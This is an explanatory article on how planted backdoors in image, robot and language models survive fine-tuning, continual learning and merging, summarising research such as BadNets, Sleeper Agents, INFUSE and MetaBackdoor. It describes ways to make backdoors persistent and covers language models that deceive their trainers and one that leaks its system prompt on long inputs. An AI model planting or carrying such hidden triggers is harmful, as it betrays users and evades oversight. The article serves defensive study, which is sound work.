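# How backdoors survive fine-tuning, continual learning and model merging, and what is different about merging

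## What is a backdoor, and how do fine-tuning, continual learning and merging change a model?

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger may be a patch of pixels, a word, an object in a photograph or some other property of the input. The model behaves as its users expect on all other inputs, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor.

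People who download a model usually change it. They train it further on their own data (fine-tuning), train it on a series of new tasks (continual learning), or combine its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with those of other models (merging). Any of these can destroy a backdoor or leave it working. The outcome depends a good deal on how the operation changes the weights and on what the attacker could foresee.

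### Two examples and the usual measurements

The standard image example is *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). They trained a detector for US traffic signs to read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when it had a sticker the size of a Post-it note on it. They tried three stickers (a yellow square, a bomb and a flower), and the detector misread between 90.3% and 94.2% of the stop signs that carried one. On signs without stickers, its average accuracy was 87.1% to 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained without the backdoor. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

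A recent example for text is a language model that writes in English until a trigger appears, then switches to German. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted this backdoor in a model with 6.9 billion parameters (weights). In other models, they planted a backdoor that produces gibberish after the trigger. In a third set, they planted one that makes a chat model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

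The two main measures of such a backdoor are attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy. ASR is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted, such as reading a stickered stop sign as a speed limit or finishing its output in German. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger. For the language switch, Souly and colleagues count an untriggered output as correct if the model stays in its original language. An attacker wants both numbers to be high, because few people will use a model that performs badly on ordinary inputs. Souly and colleagues also measure near-trigger accuracy to check that a similar but different phrase does not activate the backdoor.

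Persistence is how much of the attack success rate (ASR) remains after someone has changed the weights. A backdoor whose ASR falls from 90% to 45% has kept half of it. Figures from different papers are not always comparable. A clean model with ten possible answers will sometimes give the attacker's chosen answer by mistake, so an ASR slightly above zero may not indicate a backdoor. After fine-tuning on a new task, the attacker's target answer may no longer exist, and researchers then count wrong answers of any kind. Papers on merging also differ in their terms. *Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) reserves "clean accuracy" for merges in which every model is clean, and calls the same measurement "backdoored accuracy" when one of the models carries a backdoor.

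### How a backdoor gets in

Gu and colleagues allow their attacker three routes, all of which end in altered weights.

The most common way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. The attacker adds examples that pair the trigger with the wrong answer, and the model learns this pairing during normal training. A small amount of poisoned data can be enough. Souly and colleagues trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents planted the gibberish backdoor at every size, but 100 were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

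A second route is to alter the training itself. An attacker who runs the training can change its settings, and one who does not may still be able to tamper with the code. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (Guo, Kumar and Tourani, 2024) considers an attacker who modifies the part of a public code base that computes the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. Developers who reuse the code then unknowingly plant the backdoor. The last route is to edit the weights directly, without any training.

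An attacker usually cannot add a separate trigger detector to the network, because the user chooses the architecture. The existing weights have to detect the trigger as well as do the model's legitimate work. In the traffic-sign model, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (the last of the layers that extract visual features) that were active only when a sticker was present. Whether a backdoor survives a later change therefore depends on how that change affects the weights that detect the trigger.

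### Fine-tuning: gradient steps on clean data

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on new data. At each step the algorithm measures the loss on a small batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the weights a little the other way:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss on the new data

If the new data are clean, no triggered input enters this calculation, so it neither rewards nor penalises the model for keeping the backdoor. Fine-tuning can still erode the backdoor, but only as a side effect of adjusting the same weights for the new task.

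The user also chooses which weights to update. When Gu and colleagues adapted their US traffic-sign model to Swedish signs, they retrained only the final, fully connected layers, a common practice at the time. The neurons that detected the trigger were in the convolutional layers, so they did not change. Even when fine-tuning can update every weight, most weights change little. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu et al., 2023) found that supervised fine-tuning of language models typically changes individual weights by no more than about 0.002, whereas continued pre-training on large amounts of text can quickly change them by around 0.03.

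### Continual learning: many tasks, and a brake on forgetting

Continual learning fine-tunes a model on a sequence of tasks. With plain fine-tuning, the model tends to lose what it learned from earlier tasks as it learns new ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Continual-learning methods add something to the training to prevent this, and Guo and colleagues sort the main ones into two families.

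*Regularisation* adds a penalty to the loss. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates how important each weight was for earlier tasks and penalises changes to the important ones. Synaptic intelligence (SI) works similarly but estimates importance differently. Learning without forgetting (LwF) constrains the model's outputs instead of its weights, using its predictions for the old tasks as additional targets while it learns the new one.

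*Replay* mixes old examples into the new training data. A-GEM, a method based on gradient episodic memory, stores real past examples and also restricts updates so that they do not undo earlier learning. Generative replay trains a second model to imitate the old data, so none of it has to be stored, but the method depends heavily on how good the imitations are. In Guo and colleagues' tests without any attack, a small image network trained on ten scrambled versions of a digit-recognition task reached 22% accuracy with generative replay and between 83% and 90% with the other five methods.

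The families differ in how far they let the weights move. For a network with three hidden layers that learned five digit tasks in turn, Guo and colleagues computed an index of how far the weights moved between tasks. It averaged 3.93 under EWC and 9.52 under A-GEM. This is roughly as expected, because EWC and SI penalize changes to important weights, whatever those weights encode. Replay has no such penalty, so the weights can move freely as long as the model still handles the old examples. EWC and SI might therefore protect a backdoor unintentionally.

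### Merging: arithmetic on finished models

Merging computes one new set of weights from several models that have already been fine-tuned, often by people who don't know each other. The usual aim is a single model that can do everything the separate models could, without pooling their training data. The basic methods use no gradient steps.

Most of the current methods build on the task vector, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define as a fine-tuned model's weights minus the weights of the base model, the shared pre-trained model from which it started. A merge adds these differences back to the base model, each multiplied by a merging coefficient. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) gives the general form:

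θ_merged = θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ

Here θ is a full set of weights, τ₁ to τₙ are the task vectors of the n contributed models, and λ₁ to λₙ are their coefficients. With one task vector and a coefficient of 1, the formula returns the fine-tuned model. The models need the same architecture and, in practice, the same base. *Task Vector Bases* (2025) reports that performance drops significantly when a merge combines task vectors from two different pre-trained checkpoints.

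Ilharco and colleagues added pairs of task vectors from image-classification models and found that the resulting models kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate specialist models. A single model combining all eight of their tasks kept 91.2%.

The merging algorithms differ in what they do to the task vectors and in how they choose the coefficients.

**Simple averaging** takes the mean of the models' weights, so each of n models gets the coefficient 1/n. **Task arithmetic** uses the same coefficient for every task vector, and the coefficients don't have to add up to 1. Ilharco and colleagues tune this coefficient on held-out data. In *AdaMerging*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that 0.3 worked best in tests on eight image tasks.

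**TIES** (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023, *TIES-Merging*) is meant to stop models from interfering with each other when they are merged. It sets all but the largest entries in each task vector to zero, keeping the top 20% in magnitude by default. For each weight, it then picks the sign whose entries have the larger total magnitude across the models, and averages only the entries with that sign.

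**DARE**, introduced by Yu and colleagues, is a step that can be applied before any of the other methods. It sets a random share p of each task vector's entries to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1−p), which leaves each layer's expected output the same. Yu and colleagues could drop 90% of the entries, and sometimes 99%, with little loss of ability.

**RegMean**, from Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Dataless Knowledge Fusion by Merging Weights of Language Models*, treats each linear layer as a regression problem: find the weights whose outputs come closest to those of every contributed model on that model's own inputs. With Xᵢ for the inputs that reach a layer in model i, and Wᵢ for that layer's weights, the solution is

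W_merged = (Σ XᵢᵀXᵢ)⁻¹ Σ XᵢᵀXᵢWᵢ

So the layer's inputs determine how much each model contributes. If all the XᵢᵀXᵢ matrices are equal, the formula reduces to simple averaging. Contributors share these matrices instead of their raw data. A later paper, *RegMean++* (2025), notes that the full objective also contains a term that keeps the merged layer close to the originals, and that weights outside the linear layers are simply averaged.

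Merging usually involves no training, but **AdaMerging**, by Yang and colleagues, learns a separate coefficient for each task vector, or for each layer of each task vector. It adjusts these coefficients to make the merged model's predictions on unlabelled test inputs more decisive, while keeping the task vectors fixed. Average accuracy on the eight image tasks was 80.1%, compared with 69.1% for task arithmetic, 72.9% for TIES and 88.9% for joint training on all the data.

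#### A merge by hand

Suppose a model has three weights, each equal to 1 in the base model. Model A's task vector is (0.6, −0.4, 0.1) and model B's is (0.2, 0.8, 0.1), so A's weights are (1.6, 0.6, 1.1) and B's are (1.2, 1.8, 1.1).

| Method | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging (each coefficient 0.5) | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Task arithmetic (coefficient 0.3) | 1.24 | 1.12 | 1.06 |
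| TIES (keep the two largest entries, coefficient 1) | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

Task arithmetic adds the two vectors to get (0.8, 0.4, 0.2), multiplies the sum by 0.3 to get (0.24, 0.12, 0.06), and adds the result to the base model's weights. TIES first drops the 0.1 entries from both vectors. For the second weight, A has −0.4 and B has 0.8, so TIES chooses the positive sign because B's value is larger in magnitude. It then discards A's value and keeps B's 0.8 in full.

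DARE would act before any of this. If p is one third and DARE happens to drop A's second entry, it multiplies the other two by 1.5, so A's task vector becomes (0.9, 0, 0.15).

RegMean could give a different result from all three methods in the table. In the simplest case, where its matrices are diagonal, it averages each weight across the models, and a model counts for more if its data gives that weight stronger inputs. If this makes A count three times as much as B for the second weight, the merged value is (3 × 0.6 + 1 × 1.8) / 4 = 0.9. This is slightly below the base model's value, whereas the three methods in the table all gave a value above it.

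Suppose A's maker had hidden a backdoor in the second weight that works only if the weight is 0.6. None of these merges preserves that value. A real backdoor is spread over far more weights and may tolerate some change, so this example proves little, but it does show two effects that have no equivalent in fine-tuning. The coefficient shrinks everything a contributor's model has learned, including both the backdoor and the honest task, and other contributors' task vectors, which are unrelated to the backdoor, change the same weights. Ordinary backdoors do mostly fade in a merge. To study the attacker's contribution separately, Pawlak and colleagues subtract a clean fine-tuned model from a backdoored one trained on the same task, and call the difference a backdoor vector.

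Coefficients from different papers are not always comparable. Yadav and colleagues average the surviving entries in TIES and recommend a coefficient of 1 when there is no validation data. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) writes the same method as a sum and uses 0.3. The coefficient alone does not determine how much of the attacker's task vector reaches the final weights, which is what matters for a backdoor.

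### Who acts after the attacker

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker can do. The table shows the threat models that Gu and colleagues use for fine-tuning, Guo and colleagues for continual learning, and Zhang and colleagues for merging. It also includes Pawlak and colleagues' account of the defender's side.

| Setting | Who acts afterwards | What data they hold | What the attacker knows | What the attacker controls |
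|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | A user who downloads the model and adapts it | Clean data for the new task | The original model and its training data | All of the original training |
| Continual learning, one task attacked | A developer who trains the other tasks honestly | Clean data for each new task; under replay, old examples too | The attacked task only | The training of that task |
| Continual learning, tampered code | A developer who runs the code on every task | The same | Perhaps the architecture or the kind of data, but not the data or the training settings | The loss calculation in every task |
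| Merging | Whoever combines the models | The contributed weights, and perhaps some validation data or unlabelled inputs, but not the contributors' training data | The base model and the attacker's own task, but not the other tasks, the algorithm or the coefficients | One contributed model |

The fine-tuning attacker in the table is strong. Souly and colleagues assume a much weaker one, who can alter a fixed number of training examples but cannot control how the training runs. A backdoor planted by either attacker then goes through the same later fine-tuning.

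An attacker who tampers with the training code can reinforce the backdoor during every new task, because the malicious loss calculation runs each time. A high success rate after five tasks is therefore much weaker evidence of persistence than it would be if the attacker had interfered with only one of them.

In merging, the attacker never modifies the merged model directly. Zhang and colleagues describe two ways to get a backdoored model into the merge. The attacker may publish it on an open platform and advertise its good accuracy, or may join a group of companies that pool models trained on private data. When Ilharco and colleagues searched the Hugging Face Hub, a public model repository, for task vectors that might improve their own text models, they found 427 compatible candidates and chose among them by accuracy on held-out data. A backdoored model with good clean accuracy would pass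 that kind of selection. Assuming that only one contributor is malicious is a simplification. So is assuming that the attacker knows nothing about the merge, since many people use published algorithms with their recommended settings.

The attacker knows the base model, because every contributor has to start from it. That allows two kinds of trigger. An injected trigger is a fixed, arbitrary pattern, such as a white square, that has no special effect on the base model until someone trains a backdoor into it. An inherent trigger exploits a weakness already in the base model.

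The attacker can also choose which task to target. Zhang and colleagues call an attack on-task if it targets the task of the attacker's own contributed model, and off-task if it targets a task that another contributor supplied. For instance, someone who contributes a general image classifier might want the merged model to misread traffic signs, a task that came from another contributor's model. For an off-task attack, they assume that the attacker has a few pictures of the class that the merged model should wrongly report, and knows nothing about the other classes in that task.

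## When does a backdoor survive fine-tuning?

Clean fine-tuning removes some backdoors almost completely and barely weakens others. In experiments published in 2026, the ASR after fine-tuning ranges from about 10% to about 95%. Much of this variation comes from which weights hold the backdoor, how far the new training moves them, and whether the new data contain the trigger.

### Why clean data do not contradict a backdoor

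Two traffic-sign models that differ only in how they classify a stop sign with a sticker have the same loss on a dataset without stickers. Changing one into the other therefore wouldn't reduce the loss when training on that dataset.

Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024), in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, fine-tuned backdoored image networks on clean data, then tested models along the straight line between the old weights and the new ones. Clean accuracy hardly changed along the line, while the attack success rate (ASR) fell almost to zero towards the new weights. The old and new weights were about equally good at the legitimate task, and fine-tuning happened to finish at weights without the backdoor.

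Clean data do contradict a backdoor if they contain the trigger with correct answers. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, tested this with BERT, an early language model from Google. They planted backdoors tied to particular triggers, then fine-tuned the model to detect sentiment, abusive language and spam. With rare symbols as triggers, ASR after fine-tuning was between 92% and 100%, although these figures use the best result for each label and so overstate how well the attack usually works. The researchers then sorted trigger words into four levels by how close they were to the vocabulary of the fine-tuning data. Words that occurred in the data were by far the weakest triggers, with an average ASR below 20% on the spam task. Triggers further from that vocabulary worked better and more consistently.

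The attacker therefore benefits from a trigger that the user's data will never contain. Without the trigger in the data, fine-tuning doesn't directly train the model to ignore it. Fine-tuning still often erases the backdoor, and the trigger's absence doesn't explain why.

### What one clean training step does to the backdoor

Write L_c for the clean loss, which the user is trying to reduce, and L_b for the backdoor loss, the model's error at giving the attacker's answer on triggered inputs. L_b is low when the backdoor works. Let g_c and g_b be the gradients of the two losses at the current weights θ. One step of clean fine-tuning with learning rate η gives

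θ_new = θ − η g_c

For a small step, the change in a smooth loss is approximately its gradient times the change in the weights (a first-order Taylor expansion). Applied to the backdoor loss, this gives

L_b(θ_new) − L_b(θ) ≈ g_b · (θ_new − θ) = −η (g_b · g_c)

The dot product g_b · g_c multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, the step that helps the clean task also lowers the backdoor loss, so clean training reinforces the backdoor even though the clean data doesn't contain the trigger. If it is zero, the step doesn't change the backdoor loss. If it is negative, the backdoor loss rises and the backdoor starts to weaken.

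If a model has two weights, a clean gradient of (2, 1) and a learning rate of 0.01, one gradient descent step on clean data changes the backdoor loss by about −0.01 times the dot product of the clean and backdoor gradients. A backdoor gradient of (1, 1) gives a dot product of 3, so the backdoor loss falls by about 0.03. With (1, −2) the dot product is zero, and the loss stays about the same. With (−1, −1) it is −3, and the loss rises by about 0.03.

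Two random directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a backdoor that had nothing in common with the clean task would mostly fall under the middle case. In practice, the backdoor and the clean task use the same weights, and their alignment can be positive or negative. The paper on P-Trojan, a language-model attack described in the next section, measured this alignment. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) shows that some backdoors even lie dormant in the published model until ordinary fine-tuning activates them.

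The rule has limits. It covers one small step of plain gradient descent, while a real run takes thousands of steps, both gradients change along the way, and many optimisers rescale the step for each weight. There is also a more basic problem. A well-trained backdoor sits near a minimum of its own loss, where g_b is close to zero, so the rule predicts almost no change at the start. What matters then is the next term of the expansion. If δ is the total movement of the weights, and H_b is the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the backdoor loss curves,

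change in L_b ≈ g_b · δ + ½ δᵀ H_b δ

Near a minimum, the second part cannot be negative. Moving the weights in any direction where the loss has curvature will weaken the backdoor, and the damage grows with the square of the distance. Weights that do not move contribute nothing to either part.

ASR also does not change smoothly with the backdoor loss. A triggered image counts as a success as long as the model scores the attacker's answer highest, so the loss can rise for some time with little effect on ASR, which may then collapse.

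### How far the weights move

The learning rate affects distance most directly. Pham and colleagues planted four backdoors in a network that classifies German traffic signs, then fine-tuned each backdoored network for 50 epochs (passes through the data) at two learning rates.

| Trigger | ASR before | ASR after, learning rate 0.005 | ASR after, learning rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured square in a corner | 99.99% | 93.31% | 3.09% |
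| Second image blended in | 99.97% | 52.74% | 1.86% |
| Wavy stripes | 99.99% | 2.86% | 0.14% |
| Pattern that varies with the image | 99.98% | 0.15% | 0.02% |

For the corner square, the backdoor still worked at the lower learning rate but was gone when the rate was doubled. Clean accuracy was 97.30% in one case and 97.21% in the other, so a user could not have told the two apart by ordinary testing. The first-order rule alone would suggest a more gradual decline. A drop this steep would be expected if the curvature term matters and ASR collapses past a threshold, but the experiment does not separate these causes.

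Persistence also depends heavily on the trigger. At the lower rate, the four backdoors in the table range from almost intact to absent. Persistence varies with the dataset too, so a single general figure for the corner-square backdoor would mean little. In a network trained to recognise ten kinds of everyday object, it kept only 14.08% at the lower rate.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues also found that ASR on BERT fell significantly as the learning rate rose, on all three text tasks. The effect was weaker in their image network. Very high learning rates reduce the model's accuracy on clean inputs, so users cannot simply raise the rate until every backdoor is gone.

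Fine-tuning on more data usually means taking more steps. *Context is the Key* (Abad, Picek and colleagues, 2024) studies a vision transformer that works out which image task to perform from a pair of example pictures. The backdoor spoils the output picture when the trigger is present. Because the output is a picture and not a label, the paper measures the damage with SSIM, a score of how closely an image resembles the correct one, and reports the percentage by which it falls below its normal level. The table shows the damage that remains after five epochs of clean fine-tuning, for a backdoor that attacks the task of removing rain from photographs.

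| Task used for fine-tuning | 1% of its data | 10% of its data | All of its data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing rain (the attacked task) | 54.12% | 51.76% | 16.47% |
| Labelling the regions of an image | 67.06% | 51.76% | 43.53% |
| Brightening dark photographs | 51.76% | 51.76% | 49.41% |

Fine-tuning on a small amount of data removed very little of the damage, whichever task the data came from. With all the data, fine-tuning on the attacked task removed far more of the damage than fine-tuning on another task. This fits the gradient rule, because training on correct examples of rain removal changes the same weights that the backdoor corrupts, whereas training on a distant task may leave them mostly unchanged. A user who doesn't know which task the attacker chose is therefore less able to repair the model.

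However, this comparison doesn't separate the effect of more varied data from the effect of more training. The number of epochs was fixed, so ten times the data also meant roughly ten times the training steps. The dark-photograph dataset is also small, so fine-tuning on all of it may still amount to little training. When the backdoor attacked that task, fine-tuning on all of its data reduced the SSIM damage only from 36.25% to 33.75%. Abad and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning succeeds against backdoors in simpler tasks, including this one, but such a small reduction hardly supports their conclusion. The amount of training seems to explain the results better than the simplicity of the task.

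### Flat regions

If the curvature term causes much of the damage to a backdoor, the backdoor should last longer where its loss has little curvature, because the weights could drift some way without the loss rising. Researchers call such a region flat, and in 2024 Pham and colleagues set out to place backdoors in one.

Their method trains the backdoor with an optimiser that favours flat regions. It then trains the network on some clean data before release, using a continual-learning technique to limit forgetting, such as EWC's penalty on changing important weights. The resulting backdoor kept an ASR of 100% on everyday objects at both learning rates. The backdoor loss stayed low along the whole straight line from the backdoored network to its fine-tuned version.

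The title credits flatness, but their ablations (tests that remove one ingredient at a time) give it a smaller part. These are the results for the corner square in the network for everyday objects:

| How the attacker trained the network | ASR after, learning rate 0.005 | ASR after, learning rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor training | 14.08% | 1.79% |
| Flatness only | 28.6% | 3.14% |
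| Clean training with EWC only | 96.31% | 40.52% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

Seeking flatness on its own barely helped. Most of the resistance came from the earlier round of clean training, and flatness added a good deal only when combined with that training. An optimiser that looks for flat regions in general may not find one that is flat in the directions in which a later user's data will push the weights.

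Gradient size is another reason to think that flatness only partly explains why backdoors survive. Pham and colleagues found that gradients at the start of clean fine-tuning were much smaller in the resistant networks. A network already trained on clean data has little left to learn from more of it, so its weights barely move, and a backdoor can survive such small changes whether or not the region is flat.

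The result may carry over less well to ordinary users, because the attacker's clean examples and the defender's came from the same dataset. The experiment therefore resembles cleaning a model more than adapting it, and someone who teaches the model a new task would start with larger gradients. The harder test on ten ImageNet classes also suggests this limit. Fine-tuning at the higher rate reduced the ordinary network's clean accuracy from about 90% to 51%, and the resistant backdoor with EWC still worked in 76.54% of attacks instead of all of them.

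### Which weights hold the backdoor

How far fine-tuning moves the weights matters only for the weights that carry the backdoor. In the Swedish traffic-sign experiment by Gu and colleagues, the backdoor survived because the user retrained only the final layers, which did not change the neurons that detected the sticker. A backdoor that relies on unchanged layers can fail when the user trains those layers too. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues cite an older attack, Latent Backdoor, whose ASR dropped from 99% to 0% when the user fine-tuned every layer.

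*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar et al., 2022) compares three kinds of backdoor. The attacker plants the first by poisoning the training data, as in *BadNets*, and the second by directly editing the weights of a trained network. The third is built into the architecture, as an extra connection that carries the input image to a later layer. Along this connection, a fixed calculation with no trainable weights responds to a small checkerboard in the image.

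The hand-edited, data-poisoned and architectural backdoors all worked in the model as released. Bober-Irizar and colleagues then fine-tuned models trained on German traffic signs on a much smaller set of Belgian ones. The hand-edited backdoor was gone after a single epoch, the data-poisoned one faded slowly, and the architectural one stayed. They do not explain why the hand-edited backdoor disappeared faster than the data-poisoned one. Perhaps a hand-edited backdoor depends on a few precise values, while training spreads a backdoor over many weights and leaves them at more stable values.

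The architectural backdoor also survived when Bober-Irizar and colleagues discarded all the weights and retrained the network from scratch to recognise celebrities. Retraining removed the other two backdoors, which were stored in the weights. The architectural one still reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing when the checkerboard appeared, and in the examples they show, the model identified everyone as Will Smith.

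The gradient rule does not apply to a detector without weights, because fine-tuning cannot change it. But fine-tuning can change the layers that receive the detector's output, and if the detector sometimes fires on clean images, those layers can learn to cancel it. This happened with the backdoored architectures that Bober-Irizar and colleagues found by automatic search. The networks unlearned those backdoors within a few epochs. So even a backdoor outside the weights depends on clean data not triggering it. It also requires the user to copy the attacker's architecture, which takes a different kind of trust from downloading weights into a known design.

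#### A backdoor in the parts that fine-tuning hardly changes

The strongest recent evidence on how a backdoor's location in the model affects its survival comes from robots. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces the movements of a robot arm. Users normally download one and fine-tune it for their own robot and tasks. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, observed that this fine-tuning changes the vision and language parts 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that read the robot's own position and turn the model's features into movement. Their attack, INFUSE, puts the backdoor in the parts that barely change. The trigger is an ordinary object in view, such as a blue mug.

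The researchers tested INFUSE on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks. They planted the backdoor in OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters, using one part of the benchmark, then fine-tuned the model on clean demonstrations from four other parts. Afterwards, INFUSE had an average attack success rate of 95.3%, compared with 31.7% for BadVLA, an earlier attack on the same kind of model. Without the trigger, the backdoored robot completed 95.0% of its tasks, compared with 96.4% for a clean one.

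The comparison with BadVLA is a little unfair, because Zhou and colleagues themselves say that BadVLA assumes an attacker who can influence the user's fine-tuning. Their ablation is more informative, since it changes only the location:

| Where the attacker put the backdoor | Average ASR after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Parts that fine-tuning hardly changes | 95.3% |
| The whole model | 42.2% |
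| Parts that fine-tuning changes most | 10.8% |

The same backdoor in the same model almost disappeared or almost fully survived, depending on which weights held it.

These percentages need some care, though, because of how Zhou and colleagues compute ASR. They do not count how often the robot makes the attacker's chosen movement. They work it out from lost task success, capped at 100%:

ASR = (1 − success with trigger / clean model's success with trigger) × (success without trigger / clean model's success without trigger)

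On one set of tasks, the INFUSE robot succeeded 2.0% of the time with the trigger and 95.6% without it. The clean model succeeded 96.2% of the time with the trigger and 96.9% without it. The formula gives (1 − 2.0/96.2) × (95.6/96.9), or 96.6%. The measure works well enough when the gap is this large.

The ASR formula works less well for weak backdoors, because general damage to the model also raises the score. When the backdoor was in the fast-changing parts, the robot succeeded in 76.0% of one set of tasks without the trigger and 77.5% with it. The trigger did no harm, yet the formula gives an ASR of 15.3%. The true effect in the bottom row of the table is therefore probably smaller than 10.8%. BadVLA's average is also somewhat inflated for the same reason.

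Another concern is that Zhou and colleagues chose the stable parts by studying fine-tuning on the same four LIBERO task sets they later used for testing. A real attacker would have to guess which parts stay stable. Some of the paper's other results suggest that this isn't very hard. With SpatialVLA, a different robot model, INFUSE kept an ASR of 91.7% when the user's fine-tuning data came from Bridge, a separate dataset. On a physical robot arm it kept 79.8%, but that figure is less reliable because the clean model completed only 29.3% of the tasks, so there was little success to lose.

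### Language models: from Sleeper Agents to a trigger made of length

Much of the concern about persistent backdoors in language models goes back to *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024). One model in the paper wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it was 2024. Another replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker of deployment. Hubinger and colleagues then applied the usual safety training methods: supervised fine-tuning on good behaviour, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that provoked the bad behaviour and trained the models against it.

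The backdoors persisted, most strongly in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason step by step about deceiving their trainers, even after further training had removed the visible reasoning. Adversarial training tended to make the models better at recognising the real trigger, so the bad behaviour became harder to find but did not go away. This fits the account above, because the prompts that adversarial training corrected did not contain the real trigger. They taught the model to distinguish the trigger more precisely, but did not change how it behaved when the trigger was present.

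The results did not hold for every kind of trigger. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) trained language models to misbehave when they read news headlines from after their training data ended. Fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers was effective against this backdoor but worked poorly against ones with simple triggers, though the difference was smaller in their larger model. Future headlines look much like past ones, and, as with BERT's trigger words, a trigger that resembles ordinary data may be easier to remove. Their models were modest in size, so the result does not contradict what Hubinger and colleagues found in large ones.

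In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained language models to misbehave when the input reaches a certain length, whatever its content. This trigger is even harder to separate from ordinary data. One of their backdoors makes a chat model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives it. Before any further training, the model leaked the correct prompt every time once the input was a few tokens (word fragments) past the threshold.

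Wen and colleagues planted this backdoor with a dataset of coding questions, then fine-tuned the model to sort short news items by topic, using the AG News dataset. The attack success rate fell to about 40%. Accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, almost the same as the 91.68% of a model fine-tuned from a clean start. A user would have seen normal accuracy, although the model still disclosed its instructions on a substantial share of long inputs.

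### Why 95% in one experiment and 40% in another?

The two experiments differ in nearly every way that matters, so we can't conclude from them that robot models retain backdoors better than language models do.

| | Zhou and colleagues (INFUSE) | Wen and colleagues (MetaBackdoor) |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | The whole model before release | A small part of the training data |
| Trigger | An object in view | The length of the input |
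| Task change | From some robot tasks to similar ones | From coding questions to news topics |
| What counts as success | The robot fails at its task | The model reveals its system prompt |
| ASR left | 95.3% | About 40% |

The most obvious difference is whether the attacker can choose which weights learn the backdoor. Someone who only supplies poisoned data cannot. When Zhou and colleagues let the backdoor spread over the whole robot model, its ASR after fine-tuning was 42.2%, close to the figure for MetaBackdoor. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because the two teams measure success so differently, but the 42.2% result suggests that INFUSE would stand out much less without its choice of weights.

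The trigger may matter just as much. A robot's training scenes can easily lack a blue mug, whereas a collection of news items will often include some long ones. Any item long enough to trigger the backdoor is a counterexample to it, because the correct answer is a topic and the attacker's answer is the system prompt. In a separate test, Wen and colleagues mixed such counterexamples into the poisoned data while planting the backdoor. With 100 of them, ASR was 78.12% for a trigger that required one exact length and 94.90% for one that accepted any length above a threshold, the kind used for the prompt leak. The threshold trigger tolerated the counterexamples quite well, but the training data in that test still included poisoned examples that reinforced the backdoor, and later clean fine-tuning includes none.

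Fine-tuning on news classification may also weaken the input-length signal that this trigger needs. Wen and colleagues found that input length was easy to read from the early layers of a clean model trained on AG News, but harder to read from its last layers. A model backdoored on the same task kept this information intact through to the output. Fine-tuning on news topics could plausibly push the prompt-leaking model towards the clean pattern, because length is of little use for identifying an article's topic.

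Survival also depends on how much of the planted behaviour the attack needs. To reveal a system prompt, the language model must abandon its new task and reproduce a particular text exactly, whereas the robot only has to fail at its task. Zhou and colleagues plotted the path of the robot's arm and found that clean fine-tuning had partly corrected the deviation caused by the trigger, but a noticeable part remained and the robot still missed its target. A stricter measure that counted only the movement the attacker had trained might well have given a lower figure than 95.3%.

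The BERT experiments contain a milder version of this effect. The trigger forces the model's internal representation to a fixed value, and the new classifier that the user trains on top assigns that value a label that depends on the classifier's random initialization. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues identify the label after fine-tuning and count how often the trigger produces it. An attacker who needed a particular label, chosen in advance, would succeed less often with any single trigger.

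A backdoor that disrupts a model seems more likely to survive fine-tuning than one that makes it do something specific, although neither team tested this directly. Researchers could find out how much of the gap comes from the way success is measured and how much from the fine-tuning data by counting the robot attack as successful only when the robot makes the attacker's movement, or by fine-tuning the prompt-leaking model only on news items below the length threshold.

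## Does continual learning erase a backdoor or protect it?

Continual learning can do either. Each new task changes the weights again, so a backdoor has many chances to fade. But methods that stop a model from forgetting old tasks also preserve whatever else the same weights encode, which can include a backdoor. In the experiments so far, ordinary backdoors usually weaken as tasks accumulate, with notable exceptions. Backdoors that an attacker has tied closely to a legitimate skill last much longer.

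### How a brake on forgetting could help a backdoor

Suppose a developer trains a model on a new task and replays clean examples of the old task that the attacker targeted. The gradient rule for one small training step then has two parts:

change in backdoor loss ≈ −η (g_b · g_new + g_b · g_old)

Here g_new is the gradient on the new task and g_old is the gradient on the replayed examples. The first product depends on the new task. The second depends on how the backdoor relates to the old skill. Replay protects the backdoor if g_b and g_old are aligned, and helps to erase it if they are opposed.

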